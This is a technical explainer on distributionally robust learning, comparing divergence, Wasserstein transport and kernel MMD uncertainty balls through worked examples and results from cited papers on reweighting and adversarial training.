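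In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show that reweighting does not improve over empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training objective, in two important cases. Their analysis covers any procedure that gives each training point a weight, which may change from step to step, and follows the gradient of the weighted loss. This includes importance weighting and robust training over any uncertainty set whose distributions put weight only on the training points.

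The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training points. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters, so the total change lies in the span of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one change in that span fits all the data, so any weights on the training points that bring the training error to 0 lead to the same parameters.

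For example, suppose a model has three parameters and two training inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The weights affect how fast the first two parameters reach the values that fit the data, but not what those values are. The third parameter matters only for inputs with a non-zero third coordinate. It stays at its starting value however the training points are weighted, so the model can't learn the effect of that coordinate.

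Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. They trained it with the ordinary objective, with importance weighting and with group DRO, which raises the weight of whichever group has the higher loss. All three runs converged to the same parameters.

They extend the result to very wide networks by approximating each network with a linear model around its starting point. For squared loss, if each point's weight settles at a positive value, the difference between the reweighted and the ordinary network's predictions shrinks to 0 as the width grows. This condition excludes a weight that settles at 0, which would amount to deleting the point. With a mild penalty on the size of the parameter changes, predictions differ from those of ordinary training only by an amount of order √ε if the final training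 error is below ε. In the six-image experiment, the three methods still reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 separated them, but the training loss then no longer fell to 0.

Classification needs a separate argument because the logistic loss approaches 0 without reaching it, and the parameters grow forever. For linear classifiers, Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction of the parameters converges to the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier keeps the nearest training point as far as possible from the boundary, regardless of how the training examples are weighted.

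These theorems assume long training and either a linear model or a network so wide that it behaves almost like one. Later work has tested both assumptions. *Contextures* repeats the finding that the models are too similar for reweighting to help, and *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the classification result to a class of overparameterised nonlinear networks. Positive weights change the path of training but not the maximum-margin problem that describes its end.

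Reweighting can make a difference if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four classes of digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40 but could not tell the two small ones apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had improved evenly on all four classes by step 70. In their simplified model, weighted and unweighted training still end at the same solution. But early stopping does not reliably help. Zhai and colleagues cite earlier comparisons on real applications in which it did not give reweighting a significant advantage.

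Another way to make weights matter is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces the logistic loss with one whose tail falls as 1/marginᵅ, where the margin measures how confidently the classifier is right. The logistic loss has an exponential tail, so at large margins multiplying it by w has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin, which becomes negligible as margins grow. With the new loss, multiplying by w has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α), a factor that stays the same however large the margin is.

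Weights also matter when the model cannot fit all the training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer, with fewer parameters than data points, where the weights determine which errors remain. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) responds directly to Zhai and colleagues, whose result concerns the solution that training converges to. The response instead bounds statistical error and proves that well-chosen weights can tighten this bound in selected regions of the input space.

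These replies make reweighting more useful against shifts such as A. They do not help with C, because reweighting observed points gives no information about the loss at x = 10.

### Why classification can cancel the robust objective

When models do make mistakes, robust training can still rank them as ordinary training does. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. In a divergence ball restricted to the training support, the worst-case distribution moves weight from correctly classified points to misclassified ones. How much it can move depends only on the ordinary error rate, so the classifier with the lower error rate also has the lower robust error, unless both robust errors are 1.

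With a Pearson chi-square ball of radius r, for instance, an error rate e becomes a robust error rate of e + √(r · e · (1 − e)). At r = 0.333, error rates of 10% and 20% become about 27% and 43%. Selecting a model by robust error rate gives the same model as selecting by ordinary accuracy, even though the robust figures look more cautious.

Most classifiers train on a smoother loss than the 0-1 loss, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point (a solution where the gradient is zero) of robust training with such a loss is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers, but under mild conditions minimizing it still targets the best classifier for the training distribution. In regression, by contrast, the training loss is usually also the one that matters at deployment, so lower robust loss can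 be a real gain. For classification, Hu and colleagues propose adding assumptions about the structure of the shift, for example by reweighting whole groups instead of single points.

### A finite slope allows unseen inputs

A divergence ball around a sample keeps to the sample's support if the definition of the divergence requires the density ratio to exist everywhere. Blanchet and colleagues note that such a definition is typical in the field. Under the general definition, the ball can extend beyond the support when the slope is finite. Papers often state that every divergence ball keeps to the support. For example, Staib and Jegelka (2019) write this of "any" φ-divergence set in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, and it is true under the definition they use.

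The bound from the earlier proof also gives the largest unseen share that a ball allows. Among all distributions with unseen probability m, the cheapest lowers the probability of every observed point by the same factor, 1 − m, as shift C does. Its divergence is φ(1 − m) + slope · m, which never falls as m grows. Setting this equal to the radius r gives the maximum:

- Total variation: m/2 + m/2 = r, so m = r.
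- Reverse KL: −m − ln(1 − m) + m = r, so m = 1 − exp(−r).
- Hellinger: 2 − 2√(1 − m) = r, so m = 1 − (1 − r/2)².
- Neyman chi-square: 1/(1 − m) − 1 = r, so m = r/(1 + r).

The total variation formula applies up to r = 1 and the Hellinger formula up to r = 2. At these limits, the unseen share reaches 1. At a radius of 0.1, the four maximum unseen shares are 10%, 9.5%, 9.75% and 9.1%. The next table gives the smallest radius at which each ball contains each shift.

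| Divergence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.144 | Never | Never | Never |
| Pearson chi-square | 0.333 | Never | Never | Never |
| Total variation | 0.250 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Reverse KL | 0.131 | Never | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Hellinger | 0.068 | 2 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Neyman chi-square | 0.250 | Never | 0.111 | 0.111 |

These radii depend on the scale of φ. Some papers define total variation without the factor ½, which doubles every radius in its row.

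Reverse KL and Neyman chi-square balls can include distributions with new inputs, but every distribution in them keeps some probability on each observed point, because φ(t) grows without limit as t falls to 0. If training images show the digits 0 to 3 and deployment has only 0 and 1, these balls exclude the deployment distribution at every radius, even though it has no new inputs.

### Distance plays no part

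C and D have the same divergence in every row of the table because a given amount of unseen probability adds equally to the divergence wherever it is placed. A finite-slope ball large enough to contain C therefore also contains D, unless a limit on the possible inputs rules D out.

The limit then largely determines the robust loss. Take a total variation ball of radius 0.1. The worst-case distribution removes 0.1 of probability from x = 1, where the loss is lowest, and moves it to the input with the highest loss:

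- If inputs end at 10, the robust loss is 2.5 + 0.1 · (10 − 1) = 3.4.
- If inputs end at 1000, it is 2.5 + 0.1 · (1000 − 1) = 102.4.

With no upper limit on x, the robust loss of this model is infinite at every positive radius. Blanchet and colleagues prove more generally that, when the range of inputs is closed and bounded, some worst-case distribution puts probability only on the n observed points and one input with the highest loss in the range. Spreading the probability of unseen inputs over several of them would leave the divergence unchanged and could not raise the loss.

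A finite slope removes the zero score for models that fit all the data. The model with loss 0 at the training points and 5 elsewhere has a robust loss of 0.1 · 5 = 0.5 in the same ball. For any model with zero training loss, the objective becomes the radius times the highest loss at any allowed input. Training then has to reduce the loss at the worst allowed input, however implausible that input is. If every pixel array is allowed, the worst input may well be one that no camera would produce.

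Shift B moves each input by only 0.5, but it puts no probability on the observed points, so its divergence is the maximum possible, φ(0) + slope. A total variation ball of radius 0.99 contains a distribution with 99% of its probability at x = 1000 but excludes B. At radius 1, the ball contains every distribution, so the robust loss is the highest loss at any allowed input.

The same holds for every continuous distribution, since each gives probability 0 to any finite set of points. A continuous population is therefore at total variation distance 1 from the sample, however large the sample is. No ball in the table contains such a population unless the ball has its maximal radius, though some smaller balls can still bound the population loss.

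Grouping the inputs into bins can make a divergence finite, but its value then depends on the bins. With bins from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on, each input in the sample shares a bin with its shifted copy, so B has divergence 0. If the bins are half as wide, the inputs and their shifted copies have no bins in common, and the KL divergence is infinite again.

Divergences also don't account for distance between observed inputs. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, compare photographs by their histograms of grey levels, using a photograph that has lost some contrast as the centre. The true photograph, which has slightly darker blacks and lighter whites, has a KL divergence of 5.05 from the centre, while a version too dark to show much detail has a divergence of only 2.33. Any KL ball around the centre that contains the true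 photograph therefore also contains the dark one. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far each grey level has moved, and it places the true photograph closer to the centre, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

### Contaminated distributions

Shift C has a form that is familiar from robust statistics. In Huber's contamination model, a share ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution R and the rest from the distribution of interest:

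Q = (1 − ε) · P + ε · R

C is such a mixture, with the sample as P, ε = 0.1 and all of R's mass at x = 10. Huber was concerned with contamination in data a statistician already has, while C describes contamination at deployment. Total variation is symmetric, so it treats both kinds of contamination the same way.

Kuhn and colleagues point out that every mixture with share ε lies within total variation distance ε of P. The other finite-slope balls also contain these mixtures, up to the maximum unseen share derived above. These balls are therefore a good match for the fear that up to 10% of inputs will be of an unknown kind, provided that the range of possible inputs is realistic.

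But the total variation ball is larger than the set of mixtures. A mixture must keep at least 1 − ε of each observed point's probability, so with ε = 0.1 and inputs up to 10, the highest mean loss for the example's model is C's 3.25. The ball reaches 3.4 because all the probability that moves can come from x = 1. Some shifts also need a larger ε with mixtures than with the ball. A is at total variation distance 0.25, but a mixture needs ε = 1/3 to produce it. If only contamination is plausible, the set of mixtures is the tighter choice.

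### Restricted sets

Some papers use a divergence with a finite slope but exclude unseen inputs by definition: their set contains only the distributions within the radius that are absolutely continuous with respect to the centre. Kuhn and colleagues call this the restricted set and credit it to Ben-Tal and colleagues. The restricted and standard sets are identical for KL and Pearson chi-square, but can lead to very different answers for the other four divergences.

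In the example, the worst shift that a restricted total variation ball of radius 0.1 allows is moving 0.1 of the probability from x = 1 to x = 4. The robust loss is therefore 2.5 + 0.1 · (4 − 1) = 2.8, whether the input range ends at 10 or at 1000. For any restricted set, the robust loss cannot exceed the highest training loss, and it is zero for a model that fits all the data.

A paper may name the divergence without stating which version it uses, but the dual problem shows the difference. For a restricted set with a positive radius, under mild conditions, the robust loss is

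minimum over λ₀ and λ ≥ 0 of λ₀ + λ · r + average over the training points of λ · φ*((ℓᵢ − λ₀)/λ)

where φ*(s) is the largest value of s · t − φ(t) over all t ≥ 0. The standard set has the same objective and one extra condition:

λ₀ + λ · slope ≥ the highest loss at any allowed input

If the slope is infinite, any λ > 0 satisfies this condition, so the two versions agree. If the slope is finite, one has to know or bound the model's loss far from the data. Software that computes the robust loss from the training losses alone therefore uses a restricted set, even if it is documented as using total variation or reverse KL.

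## Check what a transport ball contains

A transport ball limits how much probability can move and how far. It can include inputs that are missing from the sample, and whether a new input is at 10 or at 1000 makes a difference. Shifting probability between inputs already in the sample uses up more of this limit when those inputs are farther apart. What the ball contains therefore depends on how the modeller measures distance.

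### Cost functions, couplings and Wasserstein distances

A cost function c(x, x′) gives the cost of moving one unit of probability from x to x′. It is never negative, and it is zero when x = x′. It is usually a distance or a power of a distance. Gao and Kleywegt note that many results also hold when the cost is not symmetric. Someone who knows that a sensor drifts only upwards can therefore assign a higher cost to downward moves.

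A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows P and x′ follows Q. It works as a transport plan, since it specifies how much probability goes from each starting point to each destination. One plan for shift C takes 0.025 from each of the four training points to x = 10, at a total cost of 0.025 · (9 + 8 + 7 + 6) = 0.75. The optimal transport cost is the cost of the cheapest plan:

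OT(P, Q) = minimum over couplings of E[c(X, X′)]

The Wasserstein distance of order p uses the p-th power of a distance d as the cost, and then takes the p-th root:

W_p(P, Q) = (minimum over couplings of E[d(X, X′)ᵖ])^(1/p)

At order 1, the distance is the average distance that probability moves under the plan that minimizes that average. Higher orders put more weight on long moves. At order infinity, only the longest move counts, so the distance is the smallest e for which some plan moves no probability further than e. The next table gives each shift's distance from the four-point sample, which is also the radius of the smallest ball around the sample that contains the shift.

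| Shift | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 1.94 | 6 |
| D | 99.75 | 315 | 996 |

For A, 1/12 of probability moves from each of x = 1, 2 and 3 to x = 4, so the order-1 distance is (3 + 2 + 1)/12 = 0.5. For B, everything moves by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5 for all three orders. The distance never decreases as the order increases, so at equal radius the order-1 ball contains the order-2 ball, which contains the order-infinity ball.

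Transport balls can also contain continuous distributions. Suppose the training points are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the population is uniform between 0.5 and 4.5. Spreading each point's quarter of the probability evenly over the half unit on either side turns the sample into the population. The average move is 0.25, so an order-1 ball of radius 0.25 contains the population, even though its total variation distance from the sample is the maximum possible. The radius needed to contain the population shrinks as the sample grows, but slowly when inputs have many dimensions.

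Gao and Kleywegt point out that total variation is the transport cost that assigns a cost of 1 to every move, whatever its length. A total variation ball is therefore a transport ball.

### The dual formula: an adversary that pays for distance

Searching over all distributions in a ball is impractical, but the robust loss has a simpler form. Gao and Kleywegt prove, under mild conditions, that for an order-p ball of radius r around the sample

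robust loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λ · rᵖ + average over i of [highest value over x of ℓ(x) − λ · d(x, xᵢ)ᵖ]

The expression in square brackets describes an adversary who can move training point xᵢ anywhere, with a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost. The adversary keeps moving the point as long as the loss increases by more than the penalty. The outer minimization chooses λ so that the total transport cost fits the radius.

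In the four-point example, the loss rises by 1 per unit of x. With order 2 and λ = 1, moving a point up by s raises its loss by s and adds a penalty of s². The net gain, s − s², is largest at s = 0.5, so every point moves up by 0.5. This requires an order-2 radius of exactly 0.5 and produces shift B. The robust loss is 3.0.

With order 1, the charge per unit of distance is constant. If λ is below 1, every upward move makes a profit and the bracket is infinite. If λ is 1 or more, no move makes a profit, so the bracket equals xᵢ. The minimum is at λ = 1 and gives

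robust loss = 2.5 + r

At a radius of 0.5, this equals 3.0, the model's mean loss under both A and B. At 0.75 it equals 3.25, the mean loss under C, and at 99.75 it equals 102.25, the mean loss under D. The values match exactly because the loss is linear and all four shifts move probability upwards. For a general loss with a slope of at most L, the mean loss under any distribution in the ball exceeds that of the sample by at most L · r.

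A similar formula holds with many features. If the loss is a weighted sum of the input's features and d is Euclidean distance, the robust loss is the mean loss plus r times the length of the weight vector. Training against the ball then amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The penalty depends only on the vector's length, so it contains no information about which way the inputs will shift.

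With a transport ball, zero loss on the training points no longer guarantees zero robust loss, as it does with a KL ball. The earlier model has loss 0 at the four training points and 5 everywhere else. A transport ball of any positive radius allows all the probability to move slightly off the training points, so this model's robust loss is 5 at every such radius, the same as its mean loss under B.

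Gao and Kleywegt advise choosing an order at least as high as the growth rate of the loss, which for squared error means order 2. With a lower order, the robust loss can be infinite. Suppose the loss grows like the square of x and inputs have no upper limit. An order-1 ball of radius 0.5 lets a share m of the probability move by 0.5/m, which adds roughly m · (0.5/m)² = 0.25/m to the mean loss. This grows without limit as m shrinks, so the robust loss is infinite.

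### A worst case on at most N + 1 points

Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst-case distribution exists for a sample of N points, then one exists with at most N + 1 points in its support. This distribution splits the probability of at most one training point between two locations. The probability of every other training point stays whole, either in place or at a new location.

The proof works by counting constraints. Each training point has up to two candidate destinations, the nearest and furthest of the points that are optimal at the best λ. Deciding how to split each training point between them is a linear program with one shared constraint, the transport budget. Such a program has a solution in which at most one training point is split.

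Suppose the training data has probability 1/4 on each of x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model has loss 0 below x = 5 and loss 1 from there on. In an order-1 ball of radius 0.5, the probability moved times the distance it moves can total at most 0.5. The shortest move that causes loss is from x = 4 to 5, which uses 0.25 · 1 = 0.25. Moving all the probability at x = 3 to 5 would use 0.25 · 2 = 0.5, but only 0.25 remains, so only half of it can move. The worst case has probability 1/4 on each of x = 1 and 2, 1/8 on x = 3 and 3/8 on x = 5, so the robust loss is 0.375.

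A worst-case distribution may not exist. Suppose the ball is the same, but the loss is 0 up to x = 5 and x − 5 above it. Moving 1% of the probability from x = 4 to x = 54 uses the whole budget and gives a mean loss of 0.49. Moving 0.1% to x = 504 gives 0.499. The mean loss approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, because moving a smaller share further always increases it slightly.

The N + 1 result improved on earlier bounds of N + 3 and N + 2, but for years nobody had an efficient way to compute a worst-case distribution with at most N + 1 points. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) gives an efficient method for losses that are the maximum of K concave functions. The method divides the radius into one budget per training point and searches over those budgets. The standard convex program for such losses can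 return a worst case with as many as K · N points.

### A budget of mass times distance

An order-1 ball limits the total of probability moved times distance moved, so a large share can move a short way or a small share a long way. This limit allows the ball to include C and exclude D. A ball of radius 0.75 just contains C, which has 10% of the probability at x = 10, but allows at most about 0.075% at x = 1000. An order-2 ball just large enough for C allows about 0.0004% there, and an order-infinity ball just large enough for C allows none. Every total variation ball that contains C also contains D.

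The same property makes transport balls poorly suited to cases where 10% of inputs could be anything. If those inputs can lie arbitrarily far from the sample, no ball of finite radius contains all the possible distributions.

A transport ball can also contain reweightings of the training data, but the radius needed depends on how far apart the groups are. In the clinic example, rural patients rise from 20% to 50% of the intake and the distribution within each group stays the same. The shift moves 0.3 of the probability from urban to rural records, so its order-1 distance is 0.3 times the distance between the two groups' distributions. If the groups are 1 unit apart, a radius of 0.3 covers the shift. If they are 10 units apart, the radius must be 3, and that ball also contains the distribution in which every record has moved by 3 units. The KL divergence is 0.223 in both cases. A transport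 ball large enough to cover a change in the proportions of distant groups therefore also contains large perturbations that may not be a concern.

The distance between inputs matters even when no input is new. Suppose all the probability at x = 1 in the four-point sample moves to either x = 2 or x = 4. Both results have a KL divergence of 0.347 from the sample because they have the same set of density ratios. Their order-1 transport distances from the sample are 0.25 for the move to x = 2 and 0.75 for the move to x = 4.

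Wasserstein distance and KL divergence also rank Gao and Kleywegt's two photographs in opposite orders because only Wasserstein distance accounts for how far mass moves. The optimal transport plan recovers the true photograph by moving the grey levels near both ends of the scale slightly outwards, but it has to move mass far across the scale to produce the dark photograph. The true photograph's KL divergence is finite, so a large enough KL ball contains it. The example therefore concerns geometry rather than support, and it would hold even if every grey level appeared in the sample many times.

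### Why a small order-infinity ball cannot reweight

In an order-infinity ball, each bit of probability may move up to the radius e, regardless of how far the rest moves. If all training points lie more than 2e apart, this limit rules out reweighting them, even approximately.

The proof uses a neighbourhood of radius e around each training point. No two neighbourhoods overlap, because an input in both would be within e of two training points, which would then be at most 2e apart. For any distribution Q in the ball, some plan turns the sample into Q without moving any probability further than e. That plan keeps all the probability from a training point within that point's neighbourhood, and none can arrive from elsewhere. Each neighbourhood therefore has the same probability under Q as its training point has in the sample.

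In the four-point example, neighbouring points are 1 apart, so the result applies to any radius below 0.5. At radius 0.4, the ball contains the distribution that moves every input up by 0.4, but no distribution in the ball moves any probability from the neighbourhood of x = 1 to that of x = 4. Between radii of 0.5 and 1, some probability can cross into the neighbourhood of another point, but an exact reweighting such as A still requires a radius of 1, the distance between neighbouring points.

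Because each point moves on its own, the robust loss simplifies to

average over i of [highest loss at any x within e of xᵢ]

This is the objective of adversarial training, which replaces each training example with the nearby version on which the model does worst. If labels stay fixed, adversarial training is therefore distributionally robust learning with an order-infinity ball. It prepares a model for shift B but, at small radii, not for a change in group proportions. Any model with loss 0 throughout the neighbourhoods has a robust loss of 0, regardless of its predictions further away.

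The order makes a large difference in practice. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) tested an image classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 84.59% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They set the radius to 8/255, measuring distance by the largest change in any pixel value, and searched each ball for the distribution on which the classifier was least accurate.

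| Ball of radius 8/255 | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|
| Order infinity | 55.54% |
| Order 2 | 25.19% |
| Order 1 | 12.89% |

Under order infinity, the adversary gains nothing from the budget for an image that the model already misclassifies or that a change of 8/255 cannot turn into an error. Under the lower orders, it can use that budget on images that need a slightly larger change. A radius taken from the adversarial training literature is therefore a much harsher test with order 1. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the search found, since the search finds bad distributions without proving that they are the worst.

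Order-infinity balls work poorly when most inputs move a little and a few move a lot. C needs a radius of 6 because 10% of its probability lies at x = 10, even though the rest needs to move only a little. Lévy-Prokhorov sets handle such cases with a second parameter, a share of the probability that may move any distance. With a share of 0.1, such a set contains both C and D. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares the two methods on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, where the task is to produce sets of labels that contain the right one. The order-infinity method needed a larger budget because it had no second parameter to account for part of the shift. Any fixed budget eventually failed as the corruption became more severe, while larger budgets made the label sets bigger and so less useful.

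### Training neural networks against a transport ball

For a neural network, even the inner step of the dual formula is hard, since the loss can have many peaks around each training point. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made it manageable by fixing the price λ instead of the radius. Their method repeats three steps:

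1. Draw a training example.
2. Move its input uphill on the loss minus λ times the squared distance from where it started.
3. Update the model's parameters on the moved example.

If the loss is smooth and λ is large enough compared with its curvature, the function in step 2 has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it quickly. The distance that the examples move then reveals the radius that the chosen price corresponds to. (Sinha and colleagues apply the radius to the average squared distance, so their 0.25 is an order-2 radius of 0.5.)

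On the MNIST digits, their model and the adversarially trained models they compared it with all had at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test images. Their model matched or beat the others against attacks too small to notice, but did worse than they did against large ones. Training their model took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that, for realistic networks, the condition on λ requires a value so large that examples hardly move and the robust objective turns back into the ordinary one. A useful adversary needs a much smaller λ, and the function in step 2 then has many peaks. Climbing from each example separately can stop at a poor peak and can also use more of the budget than necessary. In one of their two-dimensional examples, two points climb to different peaks at a total squared distance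 of 36.6. Swapping their destinations would produce the same distribution with a total of 28.0.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two remedies. The first pools the destinations found for a batch of examples and assigns each example the one that suits it best. The second trains another network to produce all the moves. This network is the gradient of a convex function, which rules out wasteful assignments. The next table shows accuracy in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain new photographs of the same ten classes. The last column averages accuracy over 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity.

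| Training method | Original test set | Under attack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 83.1 | 81.9 |
| Separate climbs | 90.1 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 76.2 | 79.2 |
| Pooled destinations | 91.4 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 83.2 |
| Network of moves | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.8 |

Robust training helped a lot against the attacks, which make the kind of small changes to each image that the method trains against. It also helped with the most severe corruptions, where the pooled method reached 74.5% and ordinary training reached 68.4%. With the mildest corruptions, ordinary training did better, reaching 91.5% compared with 89.3% for the pooled method.

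On the new photographs, all the robust models did worse than the ordinary one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe their results there as a gain in generalization, but the gain is only over the other robust methods they tested. Their two new methods scored 3.0 to 4.9 points below ordinary training on these sets, and only 1.7 points below it on the original test set. A likely reason is that a new photograph of a dog, unlike a slightly altered copy of an old one, may be far from every training image in pixel distance, so a ball sized for small perturbations would not contain this shift.

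### The cost decides what counts as near

Pixel distance often doesn't match people's judgments of which images are similar. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each scaled from 0 to 1. If a new background changes half of them by 0.5 each, the image moves by √(1536 · 0.25), or about 19.6 in Euclidean distance, which is 39 times the attack budget in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Painting over an object that covers 25 pixels moves the image by at most √75, or about 8.7, even though it may remove the only evidence for the label. A ball large enough to include the harmless background change must therefore also include the removal of the object. A ball small enough to exclude the removal also excludes the background change, so training may not penalize a model that relies on the background.

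The units in a table of measurements raise the same problem. A ten-year change in age has a transport cost of 10 if age is recorded in years and 120 if it is recorded in months. Anyone who keeps the original units is therefore choosing which shifts count as small, probably without noticing. Rescaling each column by its typical variation is a common default. Chen and colleagues also allow costs that account for correlations between features. Sinha and colleagues suggest infinite costs for features that cannot change, such as pixels outside the region where an attacker could place a sticker.

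To capture realistic changes in images, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018) measures distance between the features a network computes from two images instead of between their pixels. Two photographs of a dog on different backgrounds may then be close, depending on what the network has learned. If dogs always appeared on grass in training, the features may encode grass as part of what makes a dog, and a dog on sand can be far from a dog on grass. Learned features also change during training, so the same radius can describe different sets of images at different stages.

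### The price of changing a label

With labelled data, the cost has to cover pairs (x, y). A common choice, which Sinha and colleagues, Le and colleagues and the image experiments above all use, is to make any change of label infinitely expensive:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = d(x, x′) if y = y′, and infinite otherwise

Every distribution in the ball then has the same label frequencies as the sample. If the share of patients with a disease rises from 10% to 30%, no ball of finite radius contains the new distribution, even if sick and healthy patients have nearly identical records.

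An infinite label cost also forbids relabelling an input in place, but moving probability between inputs can sometimes produce the same distribution. Suppose half the data are at x = 0 with label "healthy" and half at x = 1 with label "ill". At deployment, 20% of the labels at each input are reversed. A transport plan can produce exactly this distribution by moving probability 0.1 from x = 1 to x = 0 with its label "ill", and 0.1 from x = 0 to x = 1 with its label "healthy". This costs 0.2 · 1 = 0.2 at order 1. If the two inputs were 50 units apart, it would cost 10. The ball can therefore include a changed relation between inputs and labels only near places where the training data already have the other label, and only if the overall label frequencies stay the same.

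The alternative is a finite label cost κ. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, use it to diagnose machine faults from data in which both the sensor readings and the recorded fault types may be wrong:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = d(x, x′) + κ if y ≠ y′, and d(x, x′) otherwise

Reversing 20% of the labels in place now gives a distribution at a distance of at most 0.2κ from the original at order 1. The distance is exactly 0.2κ if different inputs lie at least κ apart. If they are closer, it may be smaller, because inputs can move with their labels, as in the two-point example. The ball can now also contain the rise in the disease, which is at a distance of at most 0.2 · (g + κ), where g is the distance between the records of the healthy and those of the ill.

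In training, κ acts as a threshold. For each training point, the robust objective of Hernandez and colleagues compares the loss under the recorded label with the loss under every other label minus λκ. A wrong label raises the objective only if it would increase the loss by more than λκ. The multiplier λ must be at least as large as the steepest slope of the loss in the input. Models with steep losses therefore have a higher threshold for label changes, but the radius also adds more to their objective.

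The value of κ also has to suit the units of the inputs. With κ = 10, changing one label counts as much as moving one input by 10 units. If κ is very small, even a modest radius lets the adversary reverse most of the labels, which leaves little for the model to learn. At order infinity, the ball allows every label to change if κ is at most the radius, and otherwise allows no label to change except by moving inputs as before.

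## Check what a kernel discrepancy ball contains

Like a transport ball, a kernel ball can contain distributions with new inputs. With the most common kernels, however, a new input's distance from the sample stops affecting the discrepancy after a few units. The ball can therefore contain shift D, which puts a tenth of its inputs at 1000, and exclude shift A, which only reweights the sample.

### Distances built from test functions

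An integral probability metric compares two distributions by the averages of test functions. For a class F of functions, it is the largest gap between the two averages:

D(P, Q) = largest value over f in F of abs(E_Q[f] − E_P[f])

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists three standard distances that have this form and differ only in F. The third, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures the radius of a kernel ball.

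| Distance | Test functions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Values between 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein | Slope at most 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 99.75 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Kernel norm at most 1 | 0.266 | 0.183 | 0.123 | 0.123 |

For shift A, a function equal to 1 at x = 4 and 0 elsewhere gives the total variation of 0.25, and f(x) = x gives the Wasserstein distance of 0.5.

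A kernel discrepancy ball does not limit changes that leave the average of every test function the same. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhu, Diehl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the kernel k(x, y) = xy, whose test functions are straight lines through the origin. The distance is then the difference in means, so two normal distributions with mean 0 are at distance 0, however different their variances. In the four-point example, even a ball of radius 0 contains the distribution with half its probability at −997.5 and half at 1002.5, because its mean is also 2.5. With the kernel (1 + xy)² and radius 0, the ball contains every distribution with the sample's mean and variance, as in Scarf's inventory problem.

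### Mean embeddings and the MMD

A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. The table uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), which equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs one unit apart and 0.011 for inputs three units apart. Each kernel defines a space that contains weighted sums of the functions k(xᵢ, ·) and the limits of such sums. A sum with weights aᵢ has squared norm Σ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). With a Gaussian kernel, tall functions and functions that vary quickly have large norms.

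The mean embedding of a distribution P is the function μ_P(t) = E_P[k(X, t)]. For the sample, it is the average of four bumps, one centred on each training point. The MMD is the norm of the difference between two mean embeddings, and its square needs only averages of the kernel:

MMD(P, Q)² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 · E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. If P and Q lie on the same points, the squared MMD simplifies to Σ vᵢvⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), where vᵢ is the change in probability at xᵢ. For shift A, v is −1/12 at x = 1, 2 and 3 and +1/4 at x = 4, so the squared MMD is 0.0707 and the MMD is 0.266.

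A published radius may refer to the MMD or to its square, so it helps to check which. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee* (Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula above as the MMD itself, without the square root, and its algorithm for choosing a radius also omits the root.

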